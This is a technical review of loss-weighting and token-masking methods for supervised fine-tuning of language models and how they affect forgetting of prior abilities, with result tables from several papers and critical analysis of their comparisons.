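loss = −Σ (H / ln 20) · log p(target)

H is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely next tokens. Its maximum is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. In the football example, the entropy is 0.40 and the weight is 0.13. A position where a thousand names are equally probable gets a weight of 1.

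The weight depends on the position and not on the target, so tokens that the model confidently predicts correctly lose most of their influence too. To see how the balance shifts, take the earlier answer with 90 likely tokens (probability 0.98) and ten unlikely ones (probability 0.05). Suppose that at five of the unlikely tokens a single rival holds the other 0.95, and that at the other five the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens. These are the shares of the summed error, after weighting:

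| Tokens | Plain SFT | Weighted by probability | Weighted by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 likely | 16% | 79% | 1% |
| 5 unlikely, model confident of another token | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| 5 unlikely, model uncertain | 42% | 11% | 93% |

The entropy-weighted loss thus moves nearly all of the training to positions where the model is uncertain, instead of only weakening confident conflicts. Any benefit could come from this overall shift.

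### How much forgetting the entropy weights prevented

Diao and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and averaged the scores over three evaluation runs. The general score is the average of MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC:

| Training | Qwen3-4B: maths | Qwen3-4B: general | Qwen2.5-32B: maths | Qwen2.5-32B: general | GLM4-9B: maths | GLM4-9B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
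| SFT | 69.4 | −4.6 | 66.5 | −3.2 | 40.1 | −6.0 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 69.0 | −1.5 | 53.6 | −3.9 | 36.7 | −6.1 |
| Weighted by probability | 63.5 | −3.0 | 55.3 | −4.1 | 36.4 | −8.4 |
| Weighted by entropy | 69.3 | −1.0 | 65.5 | −1.1 | 39.4 | −3.9 |

Entropy weighting caused the least forgetting on all three models and improved mathematics almost as much as plain SFT. It also reduced the loss of general ability from 4.8 points to 1.6 after training on medical answers, and from 6.3 to 3.6 after training on tool use.

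For Qwen3-4B, most of the damage from SFT is on one test, the Chinese pronoun test CLUEWSC, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. MMLU fell by only 0.6 points and IFEval by 1.5. (The three scores after SFT average 76.8, not the 76.5 that Diao and colleagues print, so the average loss was 4.3 points, not 4.6.) Without CLUEWSC, the average loss is 1.05 points for SFT and 0.7 for entropy weighting, so the two methods barely differ. With the KL penalty, the CLUEWSC score rose to 89.4, well above the original model's. Mathematics training is unlikely to teach Chinese pronouns, so the changes in this score may reflect changes in how the model answers.

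The two larger models lost more general knowledge, and the entropy weights did less to prevent that loss. Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score fell by 7.2 points under SFT and by 5.1 with the weights. GLM4-9B's fell by 12.9 and 9.4. The weights therefore prevented a little over a quarter of the MMLU loss in both models. They protected instruction following better, eliminating the 32B model's 4.1-point loss on IFEval and reducing GLM4-9B's from 4.6 to 2.4. If confident conflicts are the main reason these models lost knowledge, one would expect the weights to have a larger effect on MMLU, although they do leave the conflicts some influence.

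### Why low probability can't be the whole explanation

When each token's loss was weighted by its probability, a method Wu and colleagues call Dynamic Fine-Tuning, two of the three models forgot more than with plain SFT, and all three learned less mathematics. The extra forgetting counts against the idea that large gradients from unlikely tokens destroy other abilities, since this method almost entirely removes those gradients.

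It also fits poorly with Diao and colleagues' own explanation, which is that methods based on probability alone risk amplifying the gradients of confident conflicts. A confident conflict has a low probability by definition, so Dynamic Fine-Tuning weakens its gradient. Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives "truncated" a weight of 0.0003, compared with 0.13 under entropy weighting. The two methods differ mainly in what they train on instead, with Dynamic Fine-Tuning favouring tokens the model already finds likely and entropy weighting favouring positions where the model is uncertain.

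Training mostly on likely tokens can evidently change a model a great deal. Wu and colleagues plotted the probabilities of the training tokens before and after fine-tuning. SFT mainly raised the lowest probabilities. Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised some probabilities strongly and lowered others, which left more tokens at both extremes. The tokens it made least likely were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Such large shifts in both directions may well make a model do worse on unrelated tests, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

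Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, offer a helpful way to think about such weights. Multiplying a token's loss by w has the same gradient as training towards a mixture:

target = w × (the reference token) + (1 − w) × (the model's current prediction)

The logit gradient (the prediction minus the target) is then w times the ordinary one, because the model's own prediction cancels. With the entropy weight of 0.13, the football model trains towards a probability of about 0.13 for "truncated". Dynamic Fine-Tuning sets w to the current probability p, so its target for an unlikely token is only about 2p.

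For a masked token, w is 0 and the target is whatever the model currently predicts, so training on that token neither changes the prediction nor holds it in place. If updates from other tokens shift the prediction, the target shifts with it. A KL penalty against a frozen copy of the model pulls the prediction back, and some developers combine this penalty with token weights. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using both probability weights and a KL penalty on a 744-billion-parameter model, and gives the drift caused by probability weights alone as the reason. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that no method they tried, including their own token-adaptive reweighting, completely prevented the decline in general capabilities.

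### Limiting how far a token can rise

The method in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* lets an unlikely token push on the model, but stops the push once the token has risen far enough. It borrows this from reinforcement learning, where such a limit is called a trust region. Training keeps a copy of the model from a few steps earlier and compares each target token's probability under the two:

r = p(target, current model) / p(target, earlier copy)

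Training then maximises the smaller of r and 1.28. The token's gradient is r times the ordinary one while r is below 1.28, and zero once r is above it. Every few steps the current model replaces the copy, which resets r to 1.

Just after a replacement, r is 1 for every token, so the first step is the same as in SFT and unlikely tokens dominate it just as much. The limit takes effect only in later steps, and only for tokens with a probability below 0.78, since a higher probability can't rise by 28%. If the limit held exactly, "truncated" would need about 30 replacements to get from 0.0003 to 0.5, and a token that started at 0.1 would need seven. In practice, a single step can overshoot the limit, and updates from other tokens can also push a token past it.

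The experiments used long worked solutions to mathematics problems. For each method, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best mathematics performance, which was step 700 for SFT on Qwen and step 1,300 for Proximal SFT:

| Model and tests | Original | SFT | Proximal SFT | Some SFT, then Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: seven other tests | 59.9 | 57.9 | 61.3 | 58.5 |
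| Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval alone | 73.9 | 54.4 | 73.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B: mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B: seven other tests | 52.7 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B: IFEval alone | 78.1 | 33.5 | 69.8 | 33.1 |

IFEval, one of the seven other tests, accounts for almost four fifths of Proximal SFT's advantage on Qwen. On the remaining six, plain SFT raised the average from 57.5 to 58.5 for Qwen and from 48.5 to 53.3 for Llama. Most of the forgetting in these runs is therefore a failure to follow instructions about the form of an answer. Part of that failure may come from the token limit, which was 4,096 on IFEval and 10,240 on the other tests. A model that has learned to reason at length may reach the lower limit before it finishes.

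A short phase of ordinary SFT at the start completely removed the protection on IFEval. This suggests that the damage happened early, while the unlikely tokens were still unlikely. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with new facts, the damage came late. Models may well forget ways of responding and facts at different stages of training.

More convincing evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, because the drop was on knowledge tests. After text-only mathematics training, its MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 45.4 with SFT but only to 62.4 with Proximal SFT. The two versions were about equally good at mathematics.

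How often the copy is replaced matters a great deal. (The original Qwen model scored 11.3 on AIME 2024.)

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal SFT, copy never replaced | 13.0 | 76.5 |
| Proximal SFT, copy replaced every 4 steps | 22.5 | 72.1 |
| SFT | 22.1 | 54.4 |

The model's IFEval score does not drop with a fixed copy, because the model hardly learns anything. Replacing the copy often lets the model learn as much as it does with SFT while keeping nearly all of its IFEval score.

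*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (ICML 2026) applies the same kind of token-by-token limit and claims that loss of prior knowledge "primarily results from" tokens to which the base model gives low probability. The experiments cover reasoning and decision-making tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Compared with standard SFT, clipping reduced forgetting outside the training distribution by 11.54%. After reinforcement learning, models trained with clipping performed 7.09% better. Their internal representations had also drifted less from the original model's.

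If the 11.54% is a relative reduction, nearly nine tenths of the forgetting remained, which is a modest result for a method aimed at the supposed main cause of forgetting. The smaller drift fits the claim that training on unlikely tokens changes a model widely, but drift would also be smaller if clipping merely slowed training.

### Giving most weight to tokens of middling confidence

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, ask which token weights teach the model most about the expert's answers while keeping its output distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the base model. Their solution compares each token's log-odds under the expert with its log-odds under the model. A token that the expert writes often and the model rarely writes gets a large boost, and a token that is already more likely under the model than under the expert should get none.

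The expert's probabilities are usually unknown, so Sabbaghi and colleagues replace them with a constant, 0.93. This is close to the average probability that models assign to the tokens of their own correct answers. The weight on a target with probability p is then

w(p) = p · max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(p))

where logit(p) is the target's log-odds. The weight is zero above 0.93, peaks at a probability of about 0.57 and falls back towards zero for very unlikely tokens. Multiplying it by the error 1 − p gives the size of the gradient on the target's logit:

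| Probability of the target | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

InfoSFT therefore gives the most unlikely tokens less weight than SFT does, but much more than Dynamic Fine-Tuning does. In the 100-token answer above, it would train only on the ten unlikely tokens.

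To test retention, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on science questions with many combinations of learning rate and number of passes, then plotted each checkpoint's score on the new task against its score on earlier abilities. For a given amount learned, InfoSFT's checkpoints kept the most of their earlier abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim, in which a model forgets less the more one suppresses unlikely tokens. It fits the view that training on the least likely tokens harms earlier abilities more than it helps the model learn the new task. But InfoSFT drops the most likely tokens as well as the least likely ones, so the comparison can't show which of the two changes helped.

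### Masking the uncertain tokens instead

In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) mask two kinds of tokens in each batch: those with the highest entropy, and those where the model has already moved furthest from a reference copy, measured by KL divergence. They argue that imitating one answer where several are plausible makes the model too narrow for later reinforcement learning. Diao and colleagues argue instead that training at uncertain positions is harmless, which would leave little reason to mask the high-entropy tokens.

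They trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 mathematics solutions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four competition tests was 41.7% with their method and 41.0% with plain SFT. All four tests cover mathematics, the trained subject, so they don't measure forgetting. The method also adds a penalty for moving away from the reference and a bonus for keeping entropy high at the masked positions, and the small gain could come from either.

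So the two papers don't strictly contradict each other. Diao and colleagues kept the uncertain tokens, and their models retained more general ability than with plain SFT. Liu, Sun and colleagues dropped those tokens, and their models did slightly better at mathematics than with plain SFT. That opposite choices both led to improvements is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from either one.

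Two details of this work still bear on forgetting. Liu, Sun and colleagues added their penalties because masking alone didn't protect the masked positions. Updates from the remaining tokens kept lowering entropy and raising KL divergence there, so training on the unmasked tokens also changes predictions elsewhere. They also report that the tokens selected by both masks make up about half of those selected by at least one mask. Since the two sets are the same size, about two thirds of the tokens where the model had moved furthest were also among the most uncertain. This is a large overlap, although they call the sets largely complementary. It agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that SFT shifts predictions most where the base model had been uncertain, and it makes confident conflicts seem less central to the change.

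### What a mask can prove

When masking a group of tokens reduces forgetting, training on those tokens contributed to the forgetting in that run, but their low probability may not be the reason. Unlikely tokens, such as "wait" and "alternatively" in long reasoning, often carry the style of the outside answers. A model that never trains on them may keep its old way of responding, and therefore its IFEval score, because it hasn't learned the new style.

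Masking also removes a large part of the gradient, since unlikely tokens can supply most of the summed error. A model trained without them probably learns less and its weights change less, which usually means less forgetting. To rule out smaller weight changes as the reason for any benefit, researchers can remove an equal amount of gradient from other tokens or compare models that have reached the same score on the trained task.

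Several of the experiments come close to the second control. Sabbaghi and colleagues did it most thoroughly, by comparing whole curves. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* effectively did it too, since its models matched SFT in mathematics. The entropy-weighted models of Diao and colleagues also came within about one point of SFT in mathematics, but this means little for Qwen3-4B because SFT had raised its score by only 1.1 points. The original model would also have come within about a point of SFT, with no forgetting. The 32B model is a much better test because it gained more than 20 points under both methods. Diao and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its average over all the benchmarks, including the general ones, so they used the retention scores to pick the models whose retention they report.

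The first control is rarer, but equal scores on the trained task don't remove the need for it, because two models can learn a task equally well with gradients from very different numbers of positions. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) let language models read the whole text but, to save memory, sent gradients through only the last 100 to 500 positions, whatever the probability of the tokens there. In nearly all settings, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the trained task.

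Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested what happens when training leaves out other tokens instead. They trained Gemma 2 2B on short Python problems and masked different groups of tokens. The changes below are relative to the original model's scores, and the other tests cover mathematics, science questions and database queries:

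| Masked tokens | Share of tokens | Change on other tests | Change on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| Random | 25% | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| The likeliest | 25% | −7.9% | −18.7% |
| Probability below 0.001 | 6% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Probability below 0.1 | 15% | −0.7% | −10.4% |
| Probability below 0.4 | 24% | +0.4% | 0.0% |

Masking the least likely quarter of tokens clearly works better than masking a random quarter, but it also removes more of the gradient, because those tokens contribute most of the error. It is fairer to compare the random mask with the 6% mask, which covers tokens with a probability below 0.001. The shares at the different thresholds imply that these tokens made up between about 13% and 30% of the summed error at the start of training, while a random quarter makes up about 25%. The two masks therefore removed roughly similar amounts,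 but the model forgot a third as much with the 6% mask. This is perhaps the best evidence among the masking results that unlikely tokens do more harm than their share of the gradient would suggest, though it comes from one small model.

The unmasked run is a poor baseline because it was probably unstable. It made the model worse at the task it was training on, and two small changes each removed about four fifths of the forgetting. One was masking the most likely quarter of tokens, which should have had almost no effect because their gradients are close to zero. The other was replacing LoRA with a close variant called DoRA, without any mask, which reduced the drop in scores on other tests to 8.5%. The often-quoted contrast between −38.2% and +0.4% therefore exaggerates what masking unlikely tokens achieves.

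Lowering the learning rate prevented much of the same damage as masking. When Wu, Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on every token, reducing the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ shrank the drop in performance on other tests from 34.7% to 1.6%. Adding masking at the lower rate produced a gain of 1.4%. Masking therefore made a difference of three points at the lower rate, compared with thirty-five at the higher rate.

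They also found that ordinary SFT moved Llama's weights by 17.75, measured as the length of the total change, while masked training moved them by only 0.55. This smaller change could itself explain why masking protected other abilities, so they used dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, to hold unmasked runs to a similar distance. One such run moved the weights by 0.54 and improved on the trained task by 2.9%, close to the masked model's 3.1%, but it lost 11.2% on the other tests, while the masked model gained 1.9%.

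This comparison matches the models on both weight change and trained-task score, so it appears to strongly support blaming the unlikely tokens, but the other restrained runs weaken that support. One moved further, by 0.71, and lost only 3.5%, so forgetting varied considerably for reasons unrelated to distance. Another run, trained with a KL penalty, scored 2.2% higher on the trained task even though its weight change rounds to zero. Gains of about 3% may therefore be mostly noise, in which case the matched models scored alike mainly because they had learned very little.

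## When training on unlikely tokens is needed

A model that never trains on unlikely tokens may keep more of its other abilities, but it may also fail to learn what the developer wanted to teach it. Reducing the influence of those tokens on training nearly doubled accuracy in some mathematics experiments, but it left accuracy at zero on text-art puzzles that ordinary SFT could partly teach.

### A family of losses

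In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues compare losses of the form

loss = (1 − p^α) / α

where p is the probability of the target token and α is a number the developer chooses. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

The slope of this loss in p is −p^(α−1), and the slope of p in the target's own logit is p(1 − p). The gradient on the target's logit therefore has size p^α(1 − p):

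| Probability of the target | α = 0 (cross-entropy) | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.00000000000009 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.03 |

Cross-entropy gives a target token with probability 0.05 a gradient 19 times as large as one with probability 0.95. With α = 1, the two gradients are equal. With α = 10, tokens the model doesn't already expect have almost no effect on training. With Adam, the ratios between gradients within a column matter more than their sizes.

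Li and colleagues also tried a simple cut-off, which keeps cross-entropy but leaves out every token with a probability below 0.2.

### Mathematics, medicine and text art

For mathematics, they trained each model once on 67,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, and averaged its accuracy on five tests:

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy without tokens below 0.2 | α = 1 |
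|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Wu and colleagues had already found much the same with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). DFT improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.66 points on average, against 2.09 for SFT. On Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special mathematics training, the gains were only 3.46 points for DFT and 2.05 for SFT. Li and colleagues copied most of this set-up, so their results confirm the finding but don't extend it to a new setting. The largest benefits in both papers are on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeekMath, whose developers had already trained them heavily on mathematics.

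Another experiment suggests that these models learned little new mathematics. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better when trained on only the 10% of tokens to which it gave the highest probability than when trained on all of them, whichever loss they used. The model must have predicted those tokens almost perfectly beforehand, so training on them probably helped it use abilities it already had.

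On medical reasoning, where the average target token had a probability between 0.50 and 0.59, the average scores of cross-entropy and α = 1 were within two points of each other on all four models. Some benchmarks showed larger differences, in both directions. With Llama-3.1-8B, α = 1 scored 44.9 to cross-entropy's 32.1 on the medical questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but 42.2 to cross-entropy's 52.3 on MedBullets, a set of clinical questions.

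Cross-entropy clearly worked better than α = 1 on the text-art puzzles. After training on 40,000 puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of new ones with cross-entropy and none with α = 1. The other three models solved only about 1% with cross-entropy and none with α = 1. Training with α = 1 also made Qwen2.5-7B's answers less like the correct ones, lowering their similarity score from 44.9 to 10.2 out of 100, while cross-entropy raised it to 82.5.

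This is unsurprising given the arithmetic. If training could move only the target's logit, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 19 times as long with α = 1 as with cross-entropy. Adam can offset some of that delay, but α = 1 would still favor tokens the model already finds likely, and on an unfamiliar task those are often wrong.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in seven languages that are rare in pretraining data, including Yoruba and Nepali. Cross-entropy scored higher than α = 1 in every language on both models. It averaged about 16% on each model, while α = 1 averaged 11.5% on one and 13.3% on the other. These scores are low, since guessing gets about 10% on this test, which has up to ten answer options. The models may mainly have learned to answer in the right form.

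### Prior knowledge or faulty answers?

Li and colleagues conclude that the best loss depends on how much the model already knows about the subject. Their experiments differ in other ways too, including how the models generated their test answers. In mathematics, they sampled at temperature 1, which draws each token according to its probability, so the model sometimes picks an unlikely token that ruins the solution. In medicine and on the puzzles, they used temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token.

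This matters because the losses lead to different amounts of randomness. Suppose the training answers continue a certain phrase with "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the two words those probabilities, while the average of 1 − p is lowest when it always predicts "so". Training with α = 1 therefore makes predictions sharper, which can raise accuracy at temperature 1 even if the model has learned no mathematics. Wu and colleagues also tested at temperature 1. A comparison at temperature 0 would show how much of the advantage remains.

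Another test used general instructions and three sizes of Qwen2.5. A judge preferred the answers from α = 1 to those from cross-entropy 42% of the time for the model with 3 billion parameters, 49% for 7 billion and 57% for 14 billion. Li and colleagues write that only the model's size changed, but their appendix lists learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶, from the smallest model to the largest. This fifty-fold difference could also have shifted the preference.

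In their theory, errors in the reference answers matter as well as prior knowledge. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a small step with α = 1 improves a strong model's expected accuracy more than a step with cross-entropy, given a suitable rate of wrong labels. Weakening unlikely tokens helps in this setting only because some of them are wrong. If the reference token is correct, the improvement with α = 1 is only p times the improvement with cross-entropy, so cross-entropy is never worse. If the token is wrong, the effect of cross-entropy is still 1/p times as large, but it is usually harmful.

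They also tested the effect of wrong labels on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the original labels, Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0% after training with cross-entropy and 93.4% with α = 1. After they corrupted what they call a small amount of the labels, the cross-entropy score fell to 27.0%, close to guessing among four options, while the α = 1 score fell only to 91.6%. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size is hard to trust. A few random errors would leave the correct answers in the majority, so they shouldn't cause such a large drop on their own. The cross-entropy run may have been unstable.

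How often the training answers contain errors might also explain a result that the model's prior knowledge alone doesn't. In mathematics, Li and colleagues found that the advantage of α = 1 over cross-entropy grew with the size of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters. Yet when Diao and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of that 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 55.3 and ordinary SFT scored 66.5. Their training answers came from a much stronger model, and they kept only those with a correct result. Unlikely tokens in such answers are less likely to be errors and more likely to show the model a better way to reason. The comparison is limited because the starting models differed and most of the gap between the two scores comes from two competitions with 30 problems each.

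### How much of it is replaceable wording

The method in *ProFit* follows from Liu and colleagues' finding that most unlikely tokens are wording that could have been different. It masks every token whose current probability is below a threshold. They trained five base models on 2,000 general instructions and averaged accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions:

| Model | Before training | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | ProFit |
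|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 | 41.4 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.1 | 51.2 | 56.4 | 58.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 22.4 | 27.0 |

ProFit's advantage over SFT is large on two of the Qwen3 models but about half a point or less on OLMo and Llama, where Dynamic Fine-Tuning does worse than SFT. Much of the advantage comes from avoiding the damage that SFT does. On Qwen3-4B, nearly 60% of the advantage comes from GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics on which the model scored 82.5 before training, 55.4 after SFT and 87.6 after ProFit.

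GPQA scores declined slightly as Liu and colleagues raised the threshold and masked more tokens. They suggest that the masked tokens include rare names and terms, which are often the answers to knowledge questions. They also limit their claim mainly to tasks that depend on logic, since unusual words may be desirable in creative writing.

Training on only the unlikely tokens was worse than ordinary SFT at every threshold. This suggests that a model can't learn to write good answers from those tokens alone, though they may still be useful.

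### After later reinforcement learning

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and the loss that gives the best scores after SFT may not give the best scores after reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on logic puzzles with many losses, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. Leaving unlikely tokens out of the cross-entropy loss produced the best scores after SFT but the worst after reinforcement learning, below those of plain SFT.

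One possible reason is that sharper predictions leave a model with fewer alternatives to try, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model samples. Liu and colleagues report that ProFit is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but they compared it with the base model and Dynamic Fine-Tuning, not with plain SFT. In *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL*, limiting the influence of unlikely tokens without removing them led to better results after reinforcement learning than plain SFT did. The two results may therefore reflect the difference between learning little from unlikely tokens and learning nothing from them.

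Zhang and colleagues propose weighting each token by how probable the rest of the answer is under the model being trained, compared with the model that wrote it. A token gets little weight if it leads into steps that the model being trained would rarely take. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, models trained with this weight scored three to five points higher than models trained with plain SFT, across four sizes of Qwen3. A weight that compared only the probability of the token itself did worse than plain SFT on three of the four sizes. This suggests that an unlikely token may be worth learning if the model can continue from it.

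*DIAL-OPD* (2026) gives another way to separate useful tokens from noise, although it concerns on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model scores each token. A token with a probability of 0.08 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher gets the same reward as one with 0.0001 and 0.001, because both ratios are ten, even though the second token is very unlikely under the teacher too. When the researchers replaced tokens to which both models gave a probability of at most 1%, the student learned faster and became more accurate. Replacing random tokens helped less.

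SFT methods use the same kind of signal as the student's probability, and these results suggest that this probability is more informative when combined with the writer's. A developer who has only the finished text doesn't know the writer's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that using a different model's probabilities instead still improved on plain SFT, at least when that model and the writer were both from the Qwen3 family.

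### Correcting a confident mistake

When Diao and colleagues masked the lowest-entropy tokens, the average mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 69.3 with their gradual weights. They take this as evidence that the model learns something useful from confident conflicts, where it confidently predicts a different token from the one in the training answer. But the model probably predicted most of the masked tokens correctly, so masking those, rather than the conflicts, may have lowered the score.

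Another of their variants also casts some doubt on that explanation. Its steep curve gives a position with zero entropy a weight of only 0.006, which is almost a mask, yet they list it among the variants that preserved both mathematics and general ability. The difference may come from the positions near the cut-off, where this curve still gives a weight of up to one half.

The case for training on confident conflicts is much clearer when the model is wrong. Diao and colleagues write that their method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts or deliberately teaching a model something that contradicts its beliefs, and that it preserves the original model's confident errors.

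Suppose a model gives the former head of a company a probability of 0.99, another person 0.009 and the new head, who is the correct answer, 0.001. The entropy is about 0.06, so the entropy weight is 0.02, and training pushes the correct name up only a fiftieth as hard as ordinary SFT does. Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes a thousandth as hard. Both methods are designed to weaken training on tokens that look like this correction. If training could move only the correct name's logit, Dynamic Fine-Tuning would take almost 130 times as long as cross-entropy to raise its probability to one half.

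The same calculation applies to any confident habit that a developer wants to replace. The first token of the new behaviour will usually be unlikely, so a method that ignores unlikely tokens leaves the habit in place. Later tokens matter less because they may be quite predictable after the unfamiliar opening.

### Adjusting the update after training

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, by Li, He and colleagues, raises a different objection to token weights. It shows that a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge a token's direct push on the logits but never reverse it, so training never directly lowers the target's logit, even if the target is an error. Updates from other tokens can still lower the target's probability through shared parameters, and some methods avoid the limit by subtracting the loss on tokens judged harmful.

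Their alternative, SCALE, starts with ordinary SFT using LoRA and then freezes both the original weights W and the learned change ΔW. For a hidden state h, each adapted layer computes

W h + λ ΔW h

A small trainable gate sets the multiplier λ, which can differ for every layer and token. At λ = 1 the layer keeps the full change that SFT made, and at 0 the change has no effect. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the change, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values reverse it. The gates are trained for 157 steps on 20,000 solutions, only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. The reference answers supply the preceding text but are not used as targets.

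| Model | Maths: LoRA SFT | Maths: Dynamic Fine-Tuning | Maths: SCALE | Code: LoRA SFT | Code: Dynamic Fine-Tuning | Code: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.5 | 32.8 | 37.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 | 37.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.0 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 47.3 |

SCALE has the highest scores throughout, but the comparison favours it because Li, He and colleagues trained gates with 42 different ranges for λ and report the range that scored best on the test problems. Repeating the mathematics experiment on the smallest model with three random seeds gave 37.8 again, against 32.3 for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The result is therefore stable, but SCALE still has the advantage of a range chosen on the test problems.

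They attribute much of the gain to reversal. When the two Qwen2.5-Math models solved mathematics problems, between 39% and 44% of the multipliers were negative, and setting these to zero lowered the smaller model's score by 17 points and the larger one's by 9. Zeroing them also disrupts gates that had trained to work together, so these drops probably exaggerate how much reversal contributes. In one coding experiment, removing the negative multipliers raised accuracy by almost three points.

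When the gates minimised cross-entropy on the reference answers, rather than entropy, the smallest model scored 16.2 in mathematics, hardly more than after SFT. These gates could reverse the update just as freely, so the ability to reverse it may help but isn't enough. Most of the improvement seems to depend on lowering entropy, which sharpens the model's predictions, as training with α = 1 does.

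When there is one correct and one wrong answer, lowering entropy raises the probability of whichever is already more likely, so it helps only if that is the correct one. Li, He and colleagues state this condition, and they tested only Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, on subjects on which those models already did fairly well. For the company whose former head still has a probability of 0.99, SCALE would tend to raise the probability of that wrong name even further.

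## Comparing the model's own answers with outside answers as targets

Masks and token weights keep the reference answers but change how much each token affects training. Researchers have also changed the source of the answers. A model's own answers contain few tokens that conflict with its confident predictions, so if unlikely tokens cause forgetting, training on its own answers should cause little forgetting.

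### Reinforcement learning compared with outside answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model must choose the right software call. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the team kept only answers with correct results. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. It received a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

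The team measured forgetting with six unrelated tests, including MMLU, IFEval and the programming test HumanEval. Because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of new-task accuracy. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the other tests. SFT caused considerable forgetting, most of all in mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial losses on the other tests. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

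They also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks. On a similarity score where values near 1 mean that the paragraphs' representations keep their original relations to each other, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. This is good evidence that SFT on outside answers changes a model well beyond the training tasks, although representations can change without the model losing abilities.

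### An experiment in which the nearest correct answers are known

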